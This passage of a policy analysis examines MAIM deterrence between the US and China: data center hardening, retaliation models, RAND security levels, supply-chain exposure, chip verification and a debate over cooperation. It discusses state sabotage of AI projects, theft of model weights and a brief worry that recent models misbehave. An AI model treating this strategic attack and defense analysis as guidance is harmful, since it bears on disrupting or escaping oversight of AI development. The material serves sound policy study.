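A data center is more like a plant that might soon produce a new weapon than like a retaliatory force or a city. The United States would not retaliate with a data center, so losing one would leave its missiles and sanctions intact. A city does not give its owner a way to dominate everyone else, as a data center might. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat data centers like weapons plants when they cite Iran's nuclear program. Burying such a plant makes it harder to stop, and for that reason may provoke an attack before construction is finished.

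### What better protection still achieves

Hardening has benefits that the table leaves out. It makes theft harder, cheap sabotage less likely to work, and saboteurs easier to identify.

Better security might also make a race less frantic. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If China cannot copy the work, the American lab could spend five of those months on safety tests and still finish first. If China can copy everything, the United States has no real lead, and every week of testing seems to help China. Better security would make caution less risky but would not guarantee it, because a government that no longer feared sabotage might spend the six months racing further ahead.

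How much hardening weakens MAIM depends on which attacks it stops. Fences and better passwords may defeat hired saboteurs and hackers but, as Edouard Harris says, they do not stop a cruise missile. China's chance of stopping an American project might then fall only from 0.8 to 0.7, still above the threshold, but China would have lost its milder options. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore says that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a rival could stop a project by hacking and would be less likely to use missiles. He advises anyone who prefers an American race to do the opposite, by hardening the data centers early and learning to train models across many sites.

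Hardening could also give a rival a reason to attack. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center. An American hardening program would therefore have to be finished, or at least well under way, before China decided to treat the construction as a provocation.

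The remaining part of the asymmetry argument is the narrower claim that the United States may be too weak to stop a Chinese project. If so, the United States needs better intelligence and access in China.

### Retaliation by other means

A country does not have to answer sabotage in kind. Jeremie Harris complains that the United States lacks the access to Chinese infrastructure that China has to American infrastructure, but the United States could respond with financial sanctions, tighter chip controls or military force. The idea of protecting AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation is older than MAIM. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that credible threats of this kind could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States threatened to answer a severe cyberattack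 with nuclear weapons in its 2018 nuclear posture review.

Deniable attacks are hard to deter. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes secretly hiring American criminals to cut fiber cables or damage a data center's grid connection. To deter such attacks, the United States has to be able to work out who paid the criminals, and China has to believe that the United States would then act.

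Suppose, as before, that a successful attack is worth 4 to China. Retaliation deters it only if

*a* × *w* × *L* > 4,

where *a* is the chance that the United States identifies the attacker, *w* is the chance that it then carries out its threat, and *L* is China's loss. Sanctions might cost China 10, and a military strike 100. But Washington would be far more willing to impose sanctions.

| Response | Loss to China | Chance Washington acts | Expected loss if *a* = 0.3 | Expected loss if *a* = 0.5 |
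|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 10 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Military strike | 100 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Raising the chance of identifying the attacker from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the ordinary threat of sanctions strong enough to deter. Threatening a punishment ten times worse does not help if nobody believes it will be carried out.

One advantage of sanctions is that a government can impose them on evidence that would not convince a jury, as the State Department did with Linwei Ding's company, Zhisuan. Tighter chip controls are a weaker threat than before because the US already withholds its best chips from China.

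A saboteur who must succeed several times is also easier to catch. If investigators have an independent 20 percent chance of tracing each attack, they have about a 67 percent chance of tracing at least one of five. If China used the same intermediary every time, one arrest might expose all the attacks.

Retaliation also has to come in time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no equivalent of the nuclear second strike, because whoever first gets an AGI it controls dominates everyone else. If sabotage let China win within three months, sanctions that took a year to hurt would not deter it. Mazarr doubts that any winner would gain such sudden dominance. He expects progress to be uneven across fields and discoveries to take years to turn into weapons or products. If he is right, a saboteur would know that its victim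 still had time to retaliate.

For supporters of MAIM, effective retaliation creates the same problem as hardening. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if American threats of retaliation deter Chinese sabotage, China can no longer restrain an American project. The defender of MAIM in the comments agrees that such threats would work, but calls them "effective hardening" and considers them destabilizing.

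The most extreme threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The ability to shut down China's power grid would add little to what Washington could already threaten in such a crisis.

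The Harris brothers' demand for defenses that identify the attacker holds up against this objection, because the United States' problem with covert sabotage is knowing whom to punish. Their call for an American option to match China's access to US infrastructure is less convincing, since the United States can already hurt China in other ways.

### Doubts about MAIM that equal exposure would not settle

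Most published criticism of MAIM would apply even if the two countries were equally exposed. Delaney's estimate shows how much can go wrong. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If it does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives another 60 percent to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The chance of all three is

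0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

One researcher thinks Beijing might not anticipate the danger, because influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing might also expect to catch up by stealing the finished model. Washington might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. The researcher gives reasons for and against each of these judgments.

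Delaney's estimate covers only whether China can restrain the United States. According to the asymmetry argument, deterrence already works in that direction. The balance between the two countries affects his estimate mainly through how the United States would respond. He thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China did too, and would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while still racing to develop AI itself.

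**Comparison with nuclear deterrence.** Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find none of them clearly present in MAIM. For instance, a nuclear attack is unmistakable and visible in time to respond, while AI progress is gradual and easier to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. This resolves the concerns about attribution and about whether the means of retaliation would survive, but not those about visibility and when to act, because a state that intends to strike first depends on its information even more than one that waits for an attack.

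Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as the red line that justifies sabotage. Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, objects that making a model better at programming also makes it more useful for AI research, so there may be no clear moment when a developer crosses that line. Rendall and colleagues say AI coding agents already play such a large part in AI engineering that the early stages of self-improvement are arguably visible.

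Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise trigger. They compare it to laws that require people to behave "reasonably," and say that a rival would learn where the line is from early, mild sabotage. Delaney gives a better example: no one knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. But NATO can see the jet on radar, and ambiguity about the trigger is easier to tolerate than ambiguity about what the other side is doing.

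The AI Frontiers article on observability warns that the United States could either overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might count chips and data centers correctly but miss a better algorithm, as when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot make a convincing threat against activity it cannot yet see.

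Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show whether MAIM would reduce it.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Engineers can restart a spoiled training run from the last good saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other continually, and both kept going at a slower pace. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Stopping one company's largest training run would take far fewer hits than the industry-wide attack he describes,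 but the company could try again elsewhere.

If sabotage only delays AI projects and deters nobody, unequal exposure can still change which country finishes first. Suppose the United States needs 12 more months to finish and China needs 15. If each cuts the other's speed by a quarter, they need 16 and 20 months, and the United States still finishes first. If only China can slow its rival, the United States needs 16 months and China finishes first, in 15.

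Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country gains little by obeying a threat of sabotage, because it loses its AI program whether it stops or is sabotaged. In the model, this puts *C*, the cost of being stopped, close to zero. With *C* at 1 instead of 5, a rival would need a 91 percent chance of success to deter the project, and with *C* at zero, no threat of sabotage would be enough.

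Hendrycks and Khoja expect protection costs and harsher later measures, both of which would raise *C*, but the harsher measures are the kind of escalation that the critics fear. MIRI likewise says that MAIM would have to threaten punishment as well as sabotage to be strong enough. It would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Those are easier to observe, and a state that spots a violation has more time to respond. But everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

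In his later reply, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that such promises would achieve little alone because the two governments trust each other so little, so he combines them with better intelligence and a determination not to fall far behind. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not see a decisive moment approaching. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the asymmetry argument depends on the mistaken assumption that China has already joined the race.

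These criticisms greatly weaken the idea that correcting the imbalance would make deterrence work, but two inequalities would still matter. If sabotage delays projects without stopping them, the more exposed country may lose a race it was winning. According to AI Frontiers, China can also observe its rival more easily, because American labs have lax security and Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate. Chinese firms' habit of publishing their models narrows this gap a little, but a published model does not reveal what the firm is training next.

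### Whether mutual dependence restrains both sides

China's leverage over American infrastructure may also be less dangerous than it looks, because using that leverage would reduce it. A country that stops selling transformers pushes its customers to buy elsewhere. Using an implant would reduce leverage even more, since it can lead owners everywhere to search for the others. The same reasoning applies to American control over chips.

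The disputes of 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that dependence deters restrictions. Dependence did not stop China from restricting metals and rare earths, or Washington from restricting chips and rented computers. But both governments held back at times, China by suspending some of its rules and Washington by allowing some sales of H200 chips.

Because officials can decide on export licenses case by case, a government can threaten to cut off supply several times before foreign customers find a substitute. The longer replacement takes, the more often it can do so. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment could overtake foreign ones in China in about three years, while a new rare earth mine takes about eight to open. Fear of losing customers should therefore restrain Washington over chipmaking equipment more than it restrains Beijing over rare earths. It has evidently not restrained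 Washington much, since Congress is considering tougher equipment controls.

It is hard to tell why China suspended its rules. Beijing may have worried about losing customers, feared American retaliation, or got enough of what it wanted in the talks. Only the first would show that the risk of losing leverage discourages a country from using it.

Efforts to become less dependent can also weaken restraint. Suppose a cut-off today would earn China 3, but would prompt the United States to find other suppliers, so that the same cut-off in a later crisis would be worth 4 instead of 10. If there is a 60 percent chance of such a crisis, acting now has an expected cost of

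0.6 × (10 − 4) = 3.6,

and China does better to wait. If the United States is already replacing Chinese suppliers, the later value will fall to 4 whatever China does. Waiting then preserves nothing, and China gains 3 by acting now. The American order of August 2026 on foreign grid equipment and Beijing's instruction to state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips both push in this direction.

Hidden access to networks is harder to use up than an implant. After American authorities broke up one of Volt Typhoon's relay networks and published the group's methods, it carried on through another network. But the group was only preparing quietly when it was discovered. A blackout would prompt a far more thorough search, so China has reason to save its access for something important.

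Superintelligence might be important enough to outweigh both transformer sales in the following decade and the value of keeping hackers hidden for a later war, since a government that expects a rival to dominate it permanently will not care much about either. Mutual dependence can moderate a trade dispute, and may have done so in 2025 and 2026, but it would restrain both sides least in the crisis that MAIM is meant to prevent. This part of the asymmetry argument holds. Even so, China's leverage in such a crisis would come mainly from its ability to disrupt American sites, while its control of supplies would affect how long they stayed shut.

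## Ways to reduce the exposure, their cost and their timing

Harris and Harris estimate that building a data center takes well over a year, and most remedies take longer. A site due to open in 2027 is already under construction. Its owner can still hire guards, change passwords and buy spare pumps, but can hardly move the walls or redesign the chips. Owners of sites planned for 2028 can change more if they have not yet settled the design.

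### Spare parts and new factories

Spare power equipment is cheap compared with the loss it prevents. By the depreciation method used earlier, a spare transformer that cuts an outage at a $2 billion site from six months to one saves $167 million. The transformer that went to Sandia cost nearly $3 million. At that price, a spare pays for itself if the chance of needing it during the life of the site is above

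3 ÷ 167 ≈ 1.8 percent.

Prices have risen since then, but even at $10 million the threshold would be only 6 percent. The obstacle is the long delivery time. At the 2025 average wait of 128 weeks, a large transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive in mid-2029. Harris and Harris think the government could use special powers to shorten such waits considerably. But if factories are full, moving one project up the queue delays other buyers, so this would work better for a few important sites than for the whole industry.

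Chips are much more expensive to store. At the same rate of depreciation, $1 billion of chips in a warehouse loses $200 million in value a year. Protection against a blockade of Taiwan therefore depends mainly on factories elsewhere that can package chips as well as fabricate them. Harris and Harris give capacities in wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. The table converts these to Nvidia H100s, using their figure of about 60 per wafer.

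| Step | Plant | Usable wafers a month | H100s a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC, Arizona, if it made only AI chips | 16,000 | 11.5 million |
| Packaging, early 2025 | Intel, much of it in North America | 5,000 | 3.6 million |
| Packaging, from 2028 | Amkor, Arizona | 14,500 | 10.4 million |

On these figures, packaging would limit American output to about 3.6 million H100s a year until the Amkor plant opens. After that, fabrication would be the limit. The estimates date from early 2025, when the TSMC plant was mostly making iPhone chips. Newer AI chips are larger, so fewer fit on a wafer. The memory would still come mainly from South Korea, and Amkor's plant would have about a tenth of the packaging capacity TSMC planned to have by 2028.

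Harris and Harris want the government to guarantee purchases from American packaging companies. They admit the guarantees might not matter if superintelligence arrives within about two years, because the United States probably already has enough chips to train it. If superintelligence is decades away, they argue, the plants will still be useful because customers already want more AI computing than companies can supply. The security case for new packaging plants is therefore strongest if a crisis comes after 2028.

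Rare earth mines take even longer to develop, eight years on average, so one started now would begin producing around the end of 2034. Stockpiling finished magnets, or spare pumps and fans that contain them, could help much sooner.

### Supplier bans and the rules for private sites

A government can also bar suppliers it distrusts. The August 2026 order on grid equipment will bar them from parts of the high-voltage network, and the communications regulator has restricted new models of foreign-made inverters. Neither measure stops a private company from buying Chinese cooling pumps for its server halls.

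Federal security rules also leave out many private sites. Commercial clouds that host federal AI systems must meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, but the American Security Project estimates that 70 to 77 percent of critical infrastructure operators are private and therefore outside the program. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with an agency responsible for its security, but data centers are not a sector of their own. The American Security Project wants to make them the seventeenth, with federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security.

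The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Nearly a year later, the American Security Project found that nobody had produced them. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop with talks on several competing or overlapping efforts, including a RAND standard and a framework from the government's own AI standards center (NIST 2026). By early August NIST had published a first draft of its analysis and recommendations, according to the law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The recommendations will bind a private company only if a customer or regulator requires them.

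IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* proposes rewarding large sites with faster grid connections if they adopt strong security and can reduce their power use on request. Many developers are waiting for power, so this could be worth more to them than a modest subsidy. The stronger security would also protect other electricity users, since a hacker who controlled a large data center could destabilize the grid by making the site's demand jump or collapse.

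Banning Chinese components can backfire if no one else makes them. Data center operators told Harris and Harris that some components are made only in China. If the US government banned those before anyone else could produce them, American builders would face the same shortage as under a Chinese embargo. Banning a component that has several other suppliers, such as switchgear, would cause much less disruption.

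### Inspection and replacement chips

Buyers who cannot avoid a supplier can inspect its products, although inspectors may miss a well-hidden change. Operators can also monitor the machines once they are running, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that methods that work on office networks may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster. An operator who suspects an intrusion may also hesitate to isolate the cluster, because doing so wastes expensive computing time.

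Harris and Harris propose an American replacement for the BMC, the server-management chip, that would fit existing boards. They suggest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, could support the design and that the government could guarantee sales. They give no completion date, but they say chip design takes years, so a replacement seems unlikely to reach sites opening in 2027.

Another approach is to design systems that stay secure even if some of their parts are not. Harris and Harris mention flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposed set of devices and protocols that might tolerate certain kinds of tampering. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it, is closer to ordinary use. But the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* finds gaps in the protection current AI chips offer. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies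 on the server's main processor for some of its protection, and commercial designs are not built to withstand an attacker who can physically handle the chip.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out the most widely used scale for defenses against intruders. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to withstand.

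| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states' hackers, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same hackers when the target is a top priority |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort by a state attacker they are meant to withstand. A model that interests Chinese intelligence only a little might be safe at SL4. If Beijing thought the model would soon lead to superintelligence, the developer would need SL5, even if the model itself had not changed.

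SL5 requires a completely isolated network for storing the model weights and strict limits on outside connections. Engineers have to disable most communication in the hardware, inspect devices regularly and formally verify key components. They also have to block side channels, which are signals such as radio emissions or changes in power use that reveal what a machine is doing. Harris and Harris saw a demonstration in which an attacker reconstructed the design of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption.

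The security level (SL) scale measures protection against theft, so a site could reach SL5 and still be easy to sabotage. The American Security Project notes that most water systems serving large data center clusters have few IT staff and old control software. Someone who hacks into the water utility could stop the cooling without entering the data center's isolated network.

The levels also do not cover what researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for training methods and design know-how, because these exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. The paper lists 44 ways to steal them. A company could therefore secure its weights and still have the method for making its next model stolen.

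SL5 may also conflict with protection against sabotage. Spreading work across several sites makes it harder to stop with one attack. But the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* warns that if nobody can secure the connections between sites, engineers will have to carry large amounts of data on physical storage devices. That would severely limit training across several sites or rule it out, so the developer would have to keep its most important training run in one place, where a single failure could stop it.

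### How long SL4 and SL5 would take

One security expert who often works with leading AI companies told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment" from the main companies. He also thought SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings, and several physical and personnel security specialists agreed. One reason is that protection against side channels requires space between the servers and the building's walls. Teams studying whether existing data centers could be upgraded had tentatively concluded that they could not.

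More than a year later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that private companies could reach SL3 in about one year, SL4 in two to three years, and SL5 in five years or more with active help from national security agencies. Its estimate for SL4 is no shorter than the expert's in 2025. This suggests that companies did not make rapid progress toward SL4 in the meantime, although different people made the two estimates.

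The SL5 Task Force is trying to reach SL5 sooner, by 2028 or 2029. More than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers from AI labs, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first standard, lists 43 controls and concentrates on what companies have to plan years ahead, mainly buildings, hardware and staff.

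That target is two or three years earlier than the five-year minimum implies. Part of the gap may arise because the two figures measure different things. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer could construct a suitable building now, run it with fewer restrictions, and isolate it only when the danger justifies the trouble. But the developer would also need chips that meet the task force's requirements, and the task force is unsure whether these will be available in time.

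So far, the public results are mostly documents, and no company has publicly demonstrated that it meets SL5. In April 2025, a former cyber operator told Harris and Harris that existing clusters were "not even close to being close." Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to speed up the work.

### A declared policy of retaliation

Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, 14 of whom scored possible projects at a workshop. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets first for importance. It was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also reflects how hard a project is and how much others are already doing.

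The strategy would consist of a largely classified internal document to guide officials after an attack and a short public statement warning rivals to expect consequences such as sanctions. The public statement would leave the exact response vague so that Washington could adapt it to the attack. Independent researchers could first work out what kinds of response suit the theft of model weights, the sabotage of a site or threats against an employee. Lawyers would check what the government already has authority to do. Officials from the White House, the intelligence agencies and several departments would then have to agree on a text.

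Unlike SL5, this requires no new chips or buildings, so a policy could be in place before the 2027 sites open. It could help even while those sites remain poorly protected, provided the government can identify an attacker and act. Gekker and colleagues think the government can usually identify who is behind major cyber operations but finds it harder to prove this in public. The policy would therefore have to specify how the US will respond when China denies responsibility and Washington cannot reveal its evidence.

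A public warning also has risks. Naming AI data centers as strategic assets might draw attention to their value and weakness. If Washington issued a threat and then did nothing after an attack, its later threats would be less believable.

Three of the people behind the agenda, including two founders, work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies. They have a financial interest in the agenda because it recommends more of both. RAND had independent reviewers examine it with this conflict in mind. Irregular would gain business less obviously from the proposed government deterrence strategy than from the proposals for testing and audits.

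### What could be ready for 2027 and 2028

The dates below assume that work starts in December 2026. Companies that started earlier could finish earlier.

| Remedy | Earliest likely date | Sites opening in 2027 | Sites opening in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap barriers against physical attack | Probably within months | Yes | Yes |
| Declared US response to attacks | When officials agree on one | Yes | Yes |
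| SL3 | End of 2027 | Barely | Yes |
| SL4 | End of 2028 to end of 2029 | After opening | Mostly after opening |
| SL5 | 2028–29 (task force target) or end of 2031 (Gekker and colleagues) | No | Only if the building suits it |
| Newly ordered spare for a large transformer | Mid-2029 | After opening | After opening |
| Amkor's packaging plant | 2028 | No | Possibly some chips |
| New rare earth mine | End of 2034 | No | No |

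Construction delays could give some owners another chance to reduce their exposure. About 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, mainly because of limited power supply, according to the American Security Project. An owner waiting for a grid connection could use the time to move the servers away from the outer walls or install a separate network for the cooling controls. If the concrete is already in place, only the separate network may still be practical.

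Cheap physical protection is worth having even if China never attacks. The American Security Project reports that opponents of AI have already thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside American data centers.

### What stronger security costs

Basic protection costs little compared with what the industry spends. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs another $2 billion of cyber and physical defenses by 2030. That is about 0.3 percent of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. Divided among 100 large sites, it would be $20 million each, which might pay for barriers and monitoring but not for new buildings.

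Making a site able to survive almost any failure would roughly double its price, because every system, including the AI chips, would need a duplicate. Most owners would do better to duplicate only the power and cooling equipment, which costs far less than the chips but can stop the whole site if it fails.

Gekker and colleagues argue that companies will not pay for SL5 on their own, because each extra layer of defense costs more than the last and much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. They suggest that the government share the cost, lend secure sites such as the Energy Department's, or hold every company to the same minimum security standard so that careful companies do not fall behind.

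Security also slows research. Suppose an American lab needs 24 more months to finish a project and a Chinese rival needs 30 without stolen work. If security cuts the lab's pace by a share *s*, the project takes 24 ÷ (1 − *s*) months. A 10 percent slowdown extends the project to 26.7 months and cuts the lead from 6 months to 3.3. A 20 percent slowdown eliminates the lead. But if China could copy everything in the absence of security, the lab would have no lead without it, and effective security would leave the lab better off as long as the slowdown stayed below 20 percent. Harris and Harris want better software tools for secure research to reduce the delay, and think usable prototypes could be ready within a year.

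Staff would bear much of the burden. Harris and Harris describe security measures for a project that might produce weapons of mass destruction, including detailed questions about family and travel, continuous monitoring of communications, and reviews of personal phones and laptops. Government clearance investigations also cover finances, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may involve a polygraph test. Gekker and colleagues would adapt parts of this system for AI companies but warn that overly strict rules would slow research and drive away talented people.

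Foreign researchers would be the hardest to replace, because the leading labs employ so many of them. Harris and Harris suggest expanding Limited Access Authorization, which US national laboratories use to employ foreign specialists. They would also protect companies from wrongful termination lawsuits by people dismissed for failing a background check. If checks flag mostly innocent people, as in the example of the 400 researchers, that protection would leave many loyal employees with no remedy.

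Some checks are much less intrusive. Gekker and colleagues point out that North Korean operatives have obtained remote jobs at US technology companies with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. A company can guard against this by meeting new employees in person and checking their identity, without asking about their relatives or reading their messages.

### Hardware for verifying an agreement

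US domestic security cannot stop China from racing to develop AI. Stopping that would require China to accept limits and each country to be able to check that the other was keeping to them.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris explained how tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips might work. A second chip inside would check what goes in and out, and inspectors would visit to check the seals. He likes the idea but thinks it may come too late, because designing, making, testing and installing a new chip all take a long time. AI might speed up the design.

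The experts the brothers consulted remain doubtful, even though a cheat would have to defeat something like a million enclosures to gain useful computing power. Large numbers do help the inspectors, but only if tampering leaves a trace. Suppose a country has a million sealed chips and secretly opens 10,000. If inspectors check 300 at random and always recognize a broken seal, they find at least one with a probability of

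1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

If the country can hide its work nine times out of ten, the probability falls to

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26 percent.

The inspectors would then have to check about 3,000 chips to get back to 95 percent. For the system to work, the enclosure must be very hard to open and reseal without leaving a mark, but it does not have to be unbreakable. The system would reveal nothing about chips that a government never declared.

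### Restraint and the incident channel

Some agreements would need less verification. If the United States and China promised not to attack each other's data centers, neither would have to count the other's chips, and the victim of a destructive attack would know it had been attacked, though perhaps not by whom. A promise not to keep hackers inside the other country's power grid would be far harder to check, because the intruders try to stay hidden.

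A promise between two countries would also not bind any others. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the centers hosted American military and intelligence work. That justification shows a difficulty for any ban, since armed forces and ordinary customers may use the same data center, and a government at war may regard it as a military target.

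In September 2026 the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could reduce the risk of a mistaken response, though it cannot verify limits on AI. If a cooling failure stopped a major training run during a political crisis, Washington could ask Beijing about it before deciding whether to retaliate. China might lie, so American investigators would still have to look for the cause themselves. The channel would be more useful when both governments want to avoid escalation than when one is using sabotage to win.

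### Harris and Harris against Labenz on cooperation

Harris and Harris write that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. As reasons for distrust, they cite Russia's years of violating a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles and China's refusal to discuss or even acknowledge its own nuclear buildup. Jeremie Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that people at the State Department and in the intelligence agencies who have dealt with China see no possibility of a deal under current circumstances. Any agreement would have to let the United States verify what China was doing, and the hardware for that does not exist.

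Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, read the same study as a warning against a national superintelligence project. He objects to the number of weaknesses the country would have to repair, the damage to American values and the concentration of power. He also worries that recent AI models behave badly in ways safety researchers had long predicted. He argues that people in China and the United States have more in common with each other than with AI systems. He would therefore try to create the technical and political conditions for rebuilding trust, even if success is unlikely, and accepts that this may be naive.

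Like Labenz, Harris and Harris fear losing control of AI, and Edouard Harris would fund work on verification. Labenz does not propose that the US simply trust China's word. They differ mainly over what to do until verification works. Harris and Harris want to protect American labs and disrupt Chinese projects. Labenz thinks a race would itself be so dangerous that it is better to pursue even a small chance of cooperation.

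Harris and Harris have the stronger case on secret AI development. If China promised not to train a model above a certain size, the United States would currently struggle to detect a violation, and a mistake could do great harm. But their evidence does not justify ruling out every deal. The Russian example is weak evidence of how China would behave, and the two governments have made limited agreements without special hardware to verify them. Under the 2025 trade truce, for example, American buyers could tell whether Chinese goods arrived.

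Labenz does not explain how trust would grow quickly enough to prevent a race. But his approach would still allow the United States to protect its data centers while it negotiated, by installing barriers, buying spare transformers and removing hackers from its utilities. Disrupting Chinese projects would be harder to combine with negotiation, because China would have little reason to accept inspections by a country that was sabotaging its data centers.
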